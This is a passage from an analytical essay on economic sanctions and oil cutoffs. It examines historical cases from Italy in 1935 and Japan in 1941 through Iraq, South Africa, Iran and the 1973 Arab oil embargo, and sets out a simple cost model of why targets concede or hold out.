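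The cheapest strategy is self-sufficiency, which includes stockpiling, drilling at home and making synthetic fuel. Indirect control, such as alliances with oil producers, costs more. Direct control means seizing oil fields, and Kelanic expects a state to accept those costs and risks only if its oil deficit is large and its imports are easy to block.

Nazi Germany moved up this scale. According to the historian Anand Toprani's summary in Karam, Ashford and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable 13-4*, Kelanic finds that Germany had no protective strategy before 1936, then sought self-sufficiency, relied on Romania from 1939, and tried to take Soviet oil fields in 1941 and 1942. Toprani objects that Germany often pursued several strategies at once. Kelanic replies that her theory allows for this and predicts only where a state will concentrate its efforts. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory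 harder to prove wrong.

A more important objection for present-day cases, from the political scientist Jeff Colgan, is that the theory leaves out how much harder it has become to acquire and hold an empire. Kelanic's ranking of the options by cost is therefore more useful today than her prediction of when a state will choose conquest.

### Italy and its observers, 1935–1936

The League of Nations sanctions on Italy took effect on November 18, 1935. According to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, League members considered adding oil, coal and steel but dropped the idea in January 1936 because they expected it to fail. Opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked another proposal for an oil embargo in March.

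Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Italy's oil reserves make this very unlikely. The League's experts estimated that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tons of oil in December 1935 and was using 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month in the war zone. If the army had first claim on the oil, it could have kept fighting for 23 to 40 months, and it needed only five to take Addis Ababa.

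An oil embargo could still have hurt the rest of the Italian economy, but the experts thought it would take more than three months to take full effect and would need American cooperation. Instead, American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold, according to Brandon University's *Collective failure*. Ristuccia concludes that an embargo on crude oil alone would have failed without the United States. The later journal version of the study, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), finds that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that also covered refining residues.

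Italy used the time before the sanctions to prepare. The government began stockpiling coal in early 1934, and when the sanctions started, the state railways held enough to meet national demand for about two months. In October 1935 the government took control of oil imports, and it kept fuel prices high to discourage use. The League had chosen to apply pressure gradually, partly to give Mussolini time to reconsider, but this also gave him time to prepare. Italy's later efforts to become self-sufficient reduced its imports of machinery and food, but its fuel imports rose.

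The sanctions on Italy didn't save Ethiopia, but they alarmed other governments. Mulder told Schneider, in *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, that German defense planners met in early December 1935 and discussed how to make their economy immune to sanctions. The Four Year Plan of 1936 aimed to make Germany independent in fuel within 18 months and ready for war within four years. Japan sent a secret mission to study Italy's methods, according to a CIA review of Mulder's book.

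It is hard to say how much the sanctions added to what Germany would have done anyway. Mulder points out that Germans already remembered the First World War blockade and that the country was rearming with very little foreign currency. The sanctions probably made an existing program more urgent.

Preparation also extended beyond factories and storage tanks to military strategy. The economic historian Mark Harrison notes in his review, *Nicholas, Mulder, The Economic Weapon* (2023), that fear of blockade led these governments to plan for quick victories and to attack places with the food and fuel they lacked. Hitler reportedly told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again.

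### Japan's oil clock

Japan had a large oil deficit, and its imports were easy to block. It bought more than 90 percent of its oil abroad, mostly from the United States. It first tried stockpiling and making substitutes. By 1941 it had stored about 54 million barrels, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security research center, and was making about 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel a year. It also tried to buy ahead. After the United States began to require export licenses in July 1940, the State Department approved sales of about 22 million barrels of crude to Japan, more than Japan had bought from America in any year of its war in China. When the department counted, about three quarters of that oil had not left port.

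Japan also negotiated for oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The historian Akira Iriye told Rees in *Japan's target* that the Japanese expected the United States to cut back its shipments. Mulder thinks a deal could have given Japan as much as 60 percent of the colony's output, enough for its basic needs, but Japan demanded too much and the talks failed.

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He seems to have meant to let some oil through, but officials refused to release the money to pay for it. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined the embargo.

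As with American rubber, the time Japan had before its oil ran out was its stock divided by the yearly gap between use and remaining supply. Japan imported 37.1 million barrels in 1940. Adding the 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel puts use at about 40 million barrels a year, a slight overestimate because some of the imports went into storage.

| Assumption after all imports stop | Days that 54 million barrels would last |
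|---|---|
| Use stays the same | 530 |
| War raises use by half | 345 |
| Rationing cuts use by a quarter | 730 |

American officials knew much less about the stock than this table suggests. In June 1941 the US naval attaché in Tokyo passed on estimates ranging from 6 million to almost 10.8 million tons, according to Warships Research's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024). With annual use of about 5.9 million tons, the stock would have lasted 12 to 22 months.

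A national total can also hide a shortage of one product. Japanese planners calculated that, excluding military stocks, the country would need new supplies of the best crude in about four months and of aviation gasoline in one to five months, according to the planning document *Appendix No 1*. In September 1941 Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, told an imperial conference that he had no worries about manpower or morale. "Our main problem is maintaining stockpiles of materials," he said, according to *Appendix No 5*.

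Each month that Japan negotiated, it used about 3 million barrels of oil that its navy might need in a war. Its leaders could give in, wait until they were too weak to fight, or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies while they still had fuel. They chose to seize the oil fields, and attacked American forces in Hawaii and the Philippines because they expected those forces to interfere. A target's alternatives to giving in therefore include taking what it needs by force, as well as enduring the shortage.

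Spain had no such option in the summer of 1940, when the United States briefly held up its oil shipments to discourage General Franco from joining the Axis. Civil war had exhausted the country, Hitler had no oil to spare, and Spain had no oil nearby to seize. Franco stayed out of the war. Mulder thinks this success made American officials overconfident about Japan.

Seizing the oil fields did not solve Japan's problem for long, because the oil still had to cross the sea. According to Financial History (2020), tankers were bringing home about 1.75 million barrels a month in August 1943, less than three fifths of the 1940 import rate. American submarines then targeted the tankers, and by October 1944 shipments had fallen to 300,000 barrels a month.

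### Did the embargo cause the war?

Historians disagree about whether the US embargo pushed Japan into war. The first to write about the war's origins, including Herbert Feis and Samuel Eliot Morison, held Japan solely responsible, according to Friar Musings' *The Historiography of 1941* (2026). Robert Butow, in the US National Archives' magazine Prologue, also denies that Roosevelt pushed Japan into war. He argues that Japan's high command had its own reasons to seize Southeast Asia, including the fear that Germany might get there first. Others believe that Japan would not have attacked the United States without the embargo. Marc Trachtenberg (discussed in an H-Diplo/ISSF review) thinks Roosevelt's policy toward Japan was a "backdoor" into the war in Europe, but rejects the charge that Roosevelt arranged the attack on Pearl Harbor.

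Scholars also disagree about whether this was a war for oil. Emily Meierding, whose book Karam and colleagues review alongside Kelanic's, says it wasn't, because Japan's campaign for oil was part of a larger war that had begun for other reasons. Colgan is not persuaded, because the campaign brought the United States and the Dutch East Indies into the fighting.

Part of the disagreement is about which decision needs explaining. The embargo helps explain why Japan attacked in December 1941 and not a year or two later, but it can't explain why Japan invaded China in 1937 or moved into Indochina, because both came first. Mulder adds that American rearmament would have reduced exports to Japan even without severe restrictions, so Japan might have faced a milder shortage anyway. The embargo clearly failed as coercion. It threatened enormous damage, but the United States wanted Japan to withdraw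 from China, and Japan's leaders valued their empire there more than peace.

### Reserves and self-sufficiency today

The best-known form of hardening today is the emergency oil reserve. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after an oil crisis, requires members that are net importers to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Those stocks can last much longer than 90 days if some imports continue. For example, a country that uses 1.2 million barrels a day and imports 1 million of them would have to hold at least 90 million barrels. If half its imports stopped, that reserve would last 180 days, or about 237 days if people also cut their use by a tenth. These figures assume that all the oil is usable and that pumps and pipelines can deliver it fast enough.

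China is not a full member of the IEA and doesn't publish the size of its reserves. Outside estimates from before this year's war with Iran put its crude stocks at somewhat more than a billion barrels, which would replace imports of about 11 million barrels a day for three to four months. China is also reducing its need for oil. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about half of new car sales there in 2024, but only about 9 percent of the vehicles on the road at the end of that year. Electrification can permanently reduce the need for imports, which a stockpile can't, but it takes many years and does much less to cut oil use in ships, aircraft and chemical plants.

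Russia's preparations after the sanctions of 2014 had mixed results. It created its own payment card network, which kept domestic cards working when Visa and Mastercard left in 2022. Its central bank increased its reserves from about $360 billion in 2015 to more than $600 billion in early 2022 and moved much of the money out of dollars. But it put a large share into euros and other Western currencies, and Western governments froze about $300 billion after the invasion of Ukraine. The bank had prepared for American sanctions but not for such a broad coalition. A large reserve is weak evidence that a target is prepared unless the target also controls the places where the reserve is held.

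### The cost of preparing and the limits of stocks

At $80 a barrel, the 90-million-barrel reserve in the example would cost $7.2 billion to fill. With interest at 4 percent and storage at 50 cents a barrel, keeping it would cost about $330 million a year. If the chance of a cutoff is 2 percent a year, the reserve is worth having only if it would prevent at least $16.5 billion of damage. That may be a good bargain for a country that depends on imported oil, and the oil can be sold later. Producing oil at home is often a worse bargain, because the country pays the extra cost of every barrel even if no cutoff comes.

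Governments can also give up too much for self-sufficiency. Mulder cites the Italian economist Luigi Einaudi, who observed that states trying to live off their own resources could lose political independence, because the policies this required were radical enough to close off other choices.

A stockpile only delays the damage. In an open-ended cutoff, it has to last until the sender gives up or the target finds a replacement. Japan's 54 million barrels of oil might have lasted almost 18 months without a wider war, but by then its synthetic fuel plants would have had to increase their output more than tenfold.

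## Trace hardship to the people who decide

When stocks run out and smugglers can't fill the gap, a cutoff makes people in the target country poorer. Whether the government then concedes depends on how much of the loss reaches the people with the power to concede. The test q × C > V + R treated the target as a single decision-maker, so C was simply the harm to the target. In a real government, C is the harm to those who decide, and it may be a tiny part of the harm to the country:

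C = s × H + p × L − G.

The rulers' net loss from the hardship is C = sH + pL − G, where H is the harm to the country, s is the share of it that falls on the rulers, p is the added risk that they lose power, L is the loss they would suffer if that happened, and G is what they gain from the shortage. Suppose H is 100 and the rulers bear 2 percent of it. The hardship adds 3 percentage points to their risk of losing power, losing power would be a loss of 100 to them, and they make 4 by selling scarce goods. Their net loss is then 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, compared with 100 for the country.

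### Why pain may bring no concession

Rulers can shift the hardship onto others, which lowers s. A government that controls the budget and the ports can keep soldiers, police and loyal officials supplied while everyone else goes short. If it does, national income will fall while spending on the security forces holds up, and governments will be least likely to concede where the people who suffer can neither vote nor organize. Repression also keeps p low. The research review *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries* finds substantial evidence that sanctions lead governments to repress more. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), governments do this partly to show other countries that their power is intact.

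Shortages can also be profitable. If a box of medicine costs $10 abroad and sells for $40 at home, a license to import a million boxes is worth up to $30 million. A ruler can give such licenses to supporters while independent merchants go out of business. People close to the government would then probably grow richer during the cutoff, and some would likely oppose a settlement.

Outside pressure may rally people behind a government they disliked, because leaders can blame the sender for every shortage. If so, p could be negative, and support for the government should rise when sanctions begin, especially if the demand concerns national territory or identity.

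Conceding may invite new demands (R in the test). In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argues that this matters most between adversaries, because they expect many more disputes. An ally has less to lose by conceding. But senders are readier to impose sanctions on adversaries, so they tend to use sanctions where they should expect the smallest concessions. The French withdrawal from the Aosta Valley fits this argument. The statistical support is weaker, since Bapat and colleagues found no reliable link between alliance and success.

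The target may also doubt that a concession would end the sanctions, which lowers q. Legislatures are slow to repeal sanctions laws, and a new president can reverse a predecessor's promise. A sender should therefore win more concessions if it promptly lifts some measures in return for a partial one.

### Do sanctions bring leaders down?

If hardship threatens a ruler's hold on power, C can be large even if the ruler never goes hungry. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, argues that sanctions can't coerce leaders unless they threaten their hold on power. Using data on many countries over many years, he found that leaders under economic pressure were more likely to lose office.

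But senders may choose targets whose leaders are already in trouble. In *Hazards or Hassles*, Licht (2015) adjusted for such differences in risk, used better data on how leaders left office, and found a much smaller effect. Licht concluded that sanctions rarely destabilize their targets. This conclusion is the safer starting point because it accounts for an obvious source of bias in the earlier result.

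A leader may remain fairly secure even when sanctions considerably raise the risk of losing office. Suppose a leader has an 8 percent chance of losing office in a normal year and sanctions raise it by a quarter, to 10 percent. The chance of still being in power after five years falls only from 66 to 59 percent.

The type of government also matters. In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997, correcting for how senders choose targets. Sanctions made personal dictators more likely to fall, both by coups and by more orderly means, but had little effect on the leaders of military and single-party governments. They argue that a personal dictator buys loyalty with money from aid and trade, while a ruling party or an army can raise taxes and shift spending toward supporters and police.

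The goal of the sanctions may matter too. In research summarized by E-International Relations, countries under sanctions explicitly aimed at democracy became more democratic on average, and their authoritarian leaders were more likely to lose power. However, senders may have chosen countries where democracy movements were already strong, and a new leader does not always give the sender what it wants.

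### Do people rally?

In 2015 the EU decided to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank, which threatened little of Israel's trade. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility toward Europe. In their survey experiment, which varied the kind of sanction and who imposed it, people were likely to support concessions only if a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott, a scenario the researchers considered very unlikely.

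The result in Russia was different. *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) reports a survey of 2,000 Russians in November 2016, two years after Western governments imposed sanctions over Ukraine. Respondents rated their support for the Russian leadership from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 without a prompt, 3.40 after a reminder of American sanctions, and 3.46 after a reminder of European ones. In a second survey of 1,600 people, a reminder of American sanctions raised the average from 3.59 to 3.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

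When interviewers added that the sanctions were a response to the annexation of Crimea, the average rose to 3.95. Russians were apparently rallying around the annexation, which was very popular. So if a government's approval rises after it seizes territory and comes under sanctions, the sanctions didn't necessarily cause the rise. The sanctions did lower Russians' opinion of the United States, from 2.10 to 1.92 in the first survey. Frye's later journal article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, adds that information about sanctions led some groups to withdraw support from their government.

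Reminding people of sanctions is a much weaker treatment than making them poorer, and these sanctions were aimed at particular firms and individuals, so we can learn little from the experiments about a severe embargo. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions*, found that Russians who felt some economic hardship were more likely to favor peace negotiations. Hardship may have changed their minds, or it may have hit people who were already less keen on the war. El Baz, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Western Sanctions Have Largely Spared Ordinary Russians*, report that most Russians noticed little effect on their daily lives.

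### Iraq, 1990–2003

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. Iraq earned almost all its foreign currency from oil, and its oil output fell by about 90 percent between 1989 and 1991, partly because of war damage. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) reports that national income per person fell from around $3,500 to under $700. But *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* reports that real income per person had already fallen by 57 percent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran.

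The embargo had not forced Iraq out of Kuwait by early 1991, when an American-led coalition drove its army out. The UN Security Council then kept the sanctions in place to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles.

*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) reports that Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food before sanctions. The government quickly set up a rationing system. The rations protected households from the worst of the shortage, but also made them dependent on a government that had just crushed an uprising in the south.

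In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil to buy food and medicine. President Saddam Hussein refused, calling the terms a violation of Iraq's sovereignty. The Council made a better offer in April 1995, but the first food under the resulting Oil-for-Food program did not arrive until March 1997. Turning down relief for so long suggests that the government did not feel its people's hunger as its own loss.

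The program also gave the government new ways to make money. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil through it and chose its own buyers and suppliers. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found in 2005 that the government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. The government earned roughly another $11 billion by smuggling oil outside the program.

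Yet Iraq had given up more than most people thought. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and had abandoned its biological program by about 1996. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to end the sanctions and then rebuild some of these programs.

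Sanctions deserve part of the credit for Iraq's disarmament, because they gave Saddam Hussein a reason to disarm and kept money and equipment from his weapons programs. But UN inspectors, backed by the threat of more bombing, destroyed many of the weapons and factories. Denying Iraq weapons parts also weakened it rather than coercing it.

Disarming brought Iraq little relief. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret, partly to hide its weakness from Iran, and could not prove later what it had done. American leaders also gave it reason to think that proof would not be enough. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that disarmament alone would not justify lifting them. For Saddam, who had to decide whether to comply, q was therefore close to zero.

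### The disputed child deaths

Many people came to believe that the sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children. Researchers used a small 1995 survey in Baghdad to estimate that 567,000 children had died. When interviewers went back to the same families, they could not confirm many of the deaths, but the correction got little attention.

In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a much larger survey with the Iraqi government, which supplied the interviewers in the center and south. The results for those regions implied that deaths before age five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the decline of the 1980s had continued. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites two other estimates, one of 380,000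 to 480,000 deaths for 1991 to 1998 and another of at most 68,000 extra deaths for 1991 to 1996.

Three surveys after the 2003 invasion found no large rise. The first, in 2004, counted so few deaths that its organizers thought families must be leaving some out. They interviewed all 21,000 households again, and the count was still low. That survey and the other two, in 2006 and 2011, put the death rate for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when officials entered the data. The UN quietly revised its own figures in 2009.

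*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the advocacy group GICJ, disputes the correction. The correction is still more believable than the original figure, because three later surveys agree with it and the old government could not have influenced them.

Sanctions could have done a great deal of harm even if child mortality did not rise, because it was falling in neighboring countries. Tony Blair told the British inquiry into the war that a rate of 130 per 1,000 meant about 90,000 deaths a year, which implies roughly 700,000 births. If, hypothetically, the rate would have fallen to 30 without sanctions but stayed at 40 with them, about 7,000 more children would have died each year. Reports of dying children were also useful to a government trying to turn foreign opinion against the sanctions, so the suffering may have made it less willing to concede.

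### Deaths across many countries

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, The Lancet Global Health, 2025) estimates that unilateral sanctions, defined as those the United States or the EU imposed without the UN, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 368,000 to 761,000.

Researchers compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, before, during and after sanctions. They weighted the data to make sanctioned and other countries more alike, and checked that death rates were not already diverging in the three years before sanctions began. Sanctions as a whole raised deaths before age five by about 9 percent and deaths between 60 and 80 by about 2 percent. The effect generally grew as sanctions continued.

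The main objection is that governments impose sanctions on countries in crisis, and crises also kill people. To separate the two effects, Rodríguez and colleagues used the distance between a country's UN votes and those of the likely senders. That distance affects the chance of sanctions, and they assume it has no other connection with health. The assumption is open to doubt because a government that turns against the United States may also change its economic policy. They tried to address this by controlling for trade and macroeconomic policies, and most of the results held up.

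Some of the detailed results are also puzzling. Sanctions without any economic component were linked to higher death rates in four of the seven age groups. An arms embargo or travel ban is unlikely to have killed so many people, so the method may be picking up the effects of the trouble that prompted the sanctions. UN sanctions had no statistically significant effect, although *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026) cites an earlier study that linked them to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy.

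Majdzadeh also points out that Iran's life expectancy shows no clear break after major changes in sanctions, even though few countries have faced such extensive ones. Sanctions there instead made medicines more expensive and harder to get, and interrupted treatment. Sanctions very probably cause deaths, but the estimate of 564,258 comes from a statistical model and could be much too high.

Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that 77 percent of the deaths since 1970 were among people under 15 or between 60 and 80. This matters politically because most people of those ages are outside the workforce, so they can't strike, and they rarely command troops.

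### South Africa

The end of apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, seems to show that sanctions can force a government to give up power. The UN made its arms embargo mandatory in 1977. In 1985, during an uprising in Black townships, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing loans and other banks followed. South Africa therefore suspended repayments on about $14 billion of debt. The US Congress banned new investment and many imports in 1986. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released Nelson Mandela. The first election open to all races followed in 1994.

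Sanctions could put more direct pressure on decision-makers in South Africa than in Iraq. White South Africans bore part of the economic cost and could vote, and in a 1992 referendum 69 percent of those voting backed continued negotiations. Business leaders had met the ANC in exile in September 1985. The American sanctions law also listed what South Africa had to do, and President Bush lifted the law's main sanctions in July 1991 after finding that South Africa had met the conditions.

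Other causes were at least as important. In *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), the economist Philip Levy gives most of the credit to Black political opposition, the growing economic cost of apartheid, and the collapse of Soviet communism, which made the ANC look less threatening to the government. Even the most damaging financial pressure came partly from inside the country, because the banks left largely after the uprising made their loans risky. The timing fits Levy's view, since de Klerk acted more than three years after the American law but only three months after the Berlin Wall fell. Sanctions probably brought the concession forward and made a return to the old system less attractive, but it is very unlikely that they would have ended apartheid without the opposition at home.

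### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The case that sanctions worked is stronger for the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. American and European sanctions in 2011 and 2012 roughly halved Iran's oil exports, and its currency lost more than half its value. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to ease the sanctions through negotiations. Two years later Iran agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its 19,000 installed centrifuges and to give up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. In return, it mainly received relief from sanctions.

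But the United States had also softened its demand, from insisting that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether to accepting limited enrichment under President Obama. In the terms of the test, V fell as C rose. Iran had already offered European governments a cap on enrichment in 2005, before the heaviest sanctions, and it added thousands of centrifuges while the pressure was building. Secret talks with the United States also began before Rouhani's election, and Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had the final say throughout. The hardship could therefore affect the decision without replacing the ruler.

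Later events help separate the effect of damage from the effect of the offer. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, while UN inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. His administration restored the sanctions and demanded that Iran end all enrichment and stop supporting armed groups abroad. Iran's oil exports fell even further than in 2012, but Iran made no new agreement during his first term and began to exceed the old limits in 2019. C was larger, but V had also risen, and the American withdrawal had given Iran good reason to set q very low.

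Sanctions therefore probably made a substantial contribution in 2015, but only alongside a demand that Iran's leaders could accept.

### Who pays, and who can say yes?

An assessor should name the people who would have to approve a concession and then ask:

1. What would saying yes cost them? If the demand would remove them from power or put them on trial, V is as large as L, and no likely hardship will be enough.
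2. Are the soldiers, police and officials who keep them in power still getting paid?
3. Who earns money from the shortage, and could those people block a settlement?
4. Can the people who suffer do anything the rulers fear, such as voting them out, striking or staging a coup?
5. Did the public support the disputed policy before the cutoff began?
6. Which acts would end the cutoff, who has the legal power to lift it, and would the sender's next government keep the bargain?

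## Count the sender's own costs: the 1973 oil embargo

A target can hold out for a long time when the hardship doesn't reach its decision-makers. The sender then has to hold out longer, while losing sales or arguing with its partners. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and 1974 is an unusual test of how long senders can hold out, because they grew richer during it and still ended it before getting what they had asked for.

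On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to regain land Israel had occupied since 1967. The United States flew weapons to Israel, and Arab oil producers cut supplies to make other governments pressure Israel. The producers demanded that Israel return the land, that the Palestinians get their "legitimate rights," and that the status of Jerusalem change.

### Three measures under one name

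"The embargo" often stands for three measures that began within a week of each other but involved different countries.

| Measure | Countries behind it | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | OPEC, which includes non-Arab producers such as Iran and Venezuela | Saudi crude rose from $2.37 to $7.61 a barrel | October 16 and January 1; still in force in March |
| Production cuts | Most Arab producers | Arab output in January was about 15 percent below September's | From October 17, easing in January |
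| Embargo on named countries | Most Arab producers | About 1 million barrels a day of direct American imports, plus Dutch imports | From October 18–21 until March 18 for the United States and July for the Netherlands |

The prices are estimates from the CIA bulletin *International Oil Developments* of January 4, 1974. It reports that Iran, which took no part in the cuts or the embargo, pushed for the second price increase, while Saudi Arabia argued for a much smaller one.

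The production cuts caused the shortage. The Arab producers agreed to reduce output by 5 percent a month until Israel withdrew, and in November they deepened the cut to about a quarter for the main participants. Arab output was then 4 to 5 million barrels a day below September's level. The loss was about 8 percent of world production, smaller than this year's disruption in the Gulf. On December 25 the producers replaced a further planned cut with an increase. Even so, January supplies were 4 million barrels a day below what forecasters had expected before the crisis, a shortfall equal to about 11 percent of the oil in international trade.

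The cuts also helped raise oil prices. Frightened buyers bid as much as $17.40 a barrel for Iranian oil in early December, and OPEC could cite those bids when it set new prices later that month.

The third measure targeted the United States and the Netherlands, and later Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia. The Dutch government had openly backed Israel. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004) reports that a considerable quantity of Dutch ammunition and spare parts also went to Israel in secret. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, gave Dutch support for Israel as the main reason for the embargo.

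### Why the producers could not aim the shortage

If a seller refuses to load a cargo for Texas, the buyer can send that cargo to France and bring Nigerian oil to Texas instead. If ships and refineries can adapt, an embargo on one country only changes who buys from whom. A cut in total output causes a shortage, but the shortage is spread across all importers.

The large international oil companies did most of the rerouting. *The Reckoning*, a chapter of Sampson's history of those companies, describes how Exxon used a computer system to redirect 500 tankers among 65 countries. Shell followed a rule of "equal misery." It tripled its deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, so that the Dutch were no shorter of oil than the average customer. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, demanded full supplies because the Arab producers had classed Britain as friendly.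 BP's chairman replied that he would obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should go without, and Heath backed down.

The CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973) of December 14 compared the losses that the Arab rules would have caused with the losses it expected after rerouting. These were forecasts for the first quarter of 1974, made before the producers relaxed the cuts:

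| Loss as a share of expected consumption | Under the Arab rules | After rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 percent | 13 percent |
| Western Europe | 18 percent | 13 percent |
| Japan | 6 percent | 19 percent |
| Other countries | 6 percent | 7 percent |

The CIA expected Japan to lose the most, even though it was not under embargo, because the oil companies were sending Rotterdam Iranian and Indonesian oil that would normally have gone to Japan. A complete embargo would have cut Rotterdam's usual 3.2 million barrels a day by 2.3 million. The actual drop was probably 1.0 to 1.3 million.

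American imports fell less than forecast. Mendershausen and Nehring (1974), in *Protecting the U.S. Petroleum Market Against Future Denials of Imports*, show that direct imports from Arab countries fell from about 1 million barrels a day to 65,000. But imports from Iran doubled, and total imports of crude and refined products fell by only 15 percent. Dutch crude imports fell by 14 percent from December to March.

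If oil is rerouted perfectly, the share of its supply that a country loses is roughly the share of traded oil that has disappeared multiplied by the share of its oil that it imports. The United States imported about 6.2 of the 17 million barrels it used each day, or 36 percent, so losing 11 percent of traded oil would have reduced its supply by about 4 percent. Japan imported nearly all its oil and would have lost almost 11 percent. The United States, the main target, would therefore have lost a smaller share of its oil than most of its allies if the shortage had been spread evenly.

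American imports fell by about 5 percent of consumption, though Sampson puts the loss at 7.4 percent. By either figure, the embargo hit the United States somewhat harder than if the shortage had been spread evenly, perhaps by one to three percentage points. The oil companies had obeyed the ban on sending Arab oil there, and they did not dare to make up the whole loss by diverting oil from other customers. Mendershausen and Nehring argue that Arab governments could not have enforced the ban without the companies. Concentrated ownership thus made it easier both to enforce the embargo and to spread its effects.

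### Price controls, panic and American queues

Drivers waited an hour or more for gasoline because of rising demand and federal price controls as well as the 5 to 7 percent loss. American demand had been growing by 7 percent a year and had already caused shortages before the war. Price controls then kept the price from rising enough to reduce demand to the available supply.

Suppose that drivers would pay 60 cents a gallon for the gasoline available, but the legal maximum is 45 cents. A driver who buys 12 gallons saves $1.80, and will wait in line as long as the saving seems worth it. The wait cancels out much of the saving and brings no extra oil into the country.

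The controls also discouraged imports. Federal rules made companies that imported crude share it with competitors, and Mendershausen and Nehring think this led some companies to supply refineries in Europe, Japan and the Caribbean instead. American imports of crude oil alone fell by 33 percent, more than twice as steeply as total imports. Officials allocated gasoline within the country largely according to past sales, so supplies could not readily shift when drivers changed their plans.

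Panic buying made the lines at gas stations longer. The country had roughly 100 million cars. If drivers had kept five more gallons than usual in each tank, an extra 12 million barrels would have sat unused, equal to almost two days of national gasoline use.

The hardship did little to help the Arab cause. In opinion polls, Americans blamed the oil companies more than the Arab governments, according to Sampson, and the companies' record profits that winter made them easy to suspect.

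### What Europe and Japan conceded

The producers were most successful when they demanded public statements. On November 6 the members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation of the land it had taken in 1967 and said that a settlement must take account of the Palestinians' legitimate rights. The Arab producers then exempted them, except for the Netherlands, from December's 5 percent cut. The Dutch had also signed the statement but remained under embargo, and they offered no further concessions.

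Japan issued a similar statement the same day, but it did not satisfy the Arab producers. On November 22 Japan went further, calling for Israel to withdraw from all the land, supporting Palestinian self-determination and threatening to "reconsider" its policy toward Israel. It also promised Middle Eastern countries up to $3.3 billion in aid, though it apparently failed to keep many of these promises. On December 25 the Arab producers classed Japan as friendly.

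Licklider (1988), in *The Power of Oil*, examined these decisions in the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, using interviews and each country's policy record from 1967 to 1982. He found little change that mattered. The Dutch had already supported a similar United Nations resolution in 1972. Japan reportedly faced demands to break relations with Israel, end all trade with it, give the Arabs military aid and press the United States to change its policy. It did not break relations, end trade or send arms, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger does not seem to have found Japan's pressure on the United States significant. European Community members did refuse to let the United States use their bases for its airlift to Israel. Licklider considers this the only shift that might have been more than rhetoric.

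All five countries moved closer to the Arab position over the next decade. But almost none of the Dutch, Canadians and Americans Licklider interviewed mentioned fear of another cutoff. He attributes the shift partly to the producers' new wealth, which made them important customers, and partly to growing sympathy for the Palestinians. Oil supply remained a concern in Britain and Japan, though usually not the main one.

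### What the United States conceded

The main demands depended on the United States, the only country with much influence over Israel. Kissinger was arranging talks to separate the Israeli, Egyptian and Syrian armies, a process that diplomats called disengagement. Saunders (1974), in *Saudi Position on Lifting the Oil Embargo*, a memo to Kissinger from a member of his staff, traces how the Saudi terms shrank during those talks:

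- In early November, the embargo would end only after Israel had withdrawn to its 1967 borders and the Arabs had regained their rights in Jerusalem.
- In late November, a schedule for withdrawal might be enough, or even a private Israeli assurance.
- In mid-December, King Faisal wanted the United States to announce that disengagement was a step toward total withdrawal.
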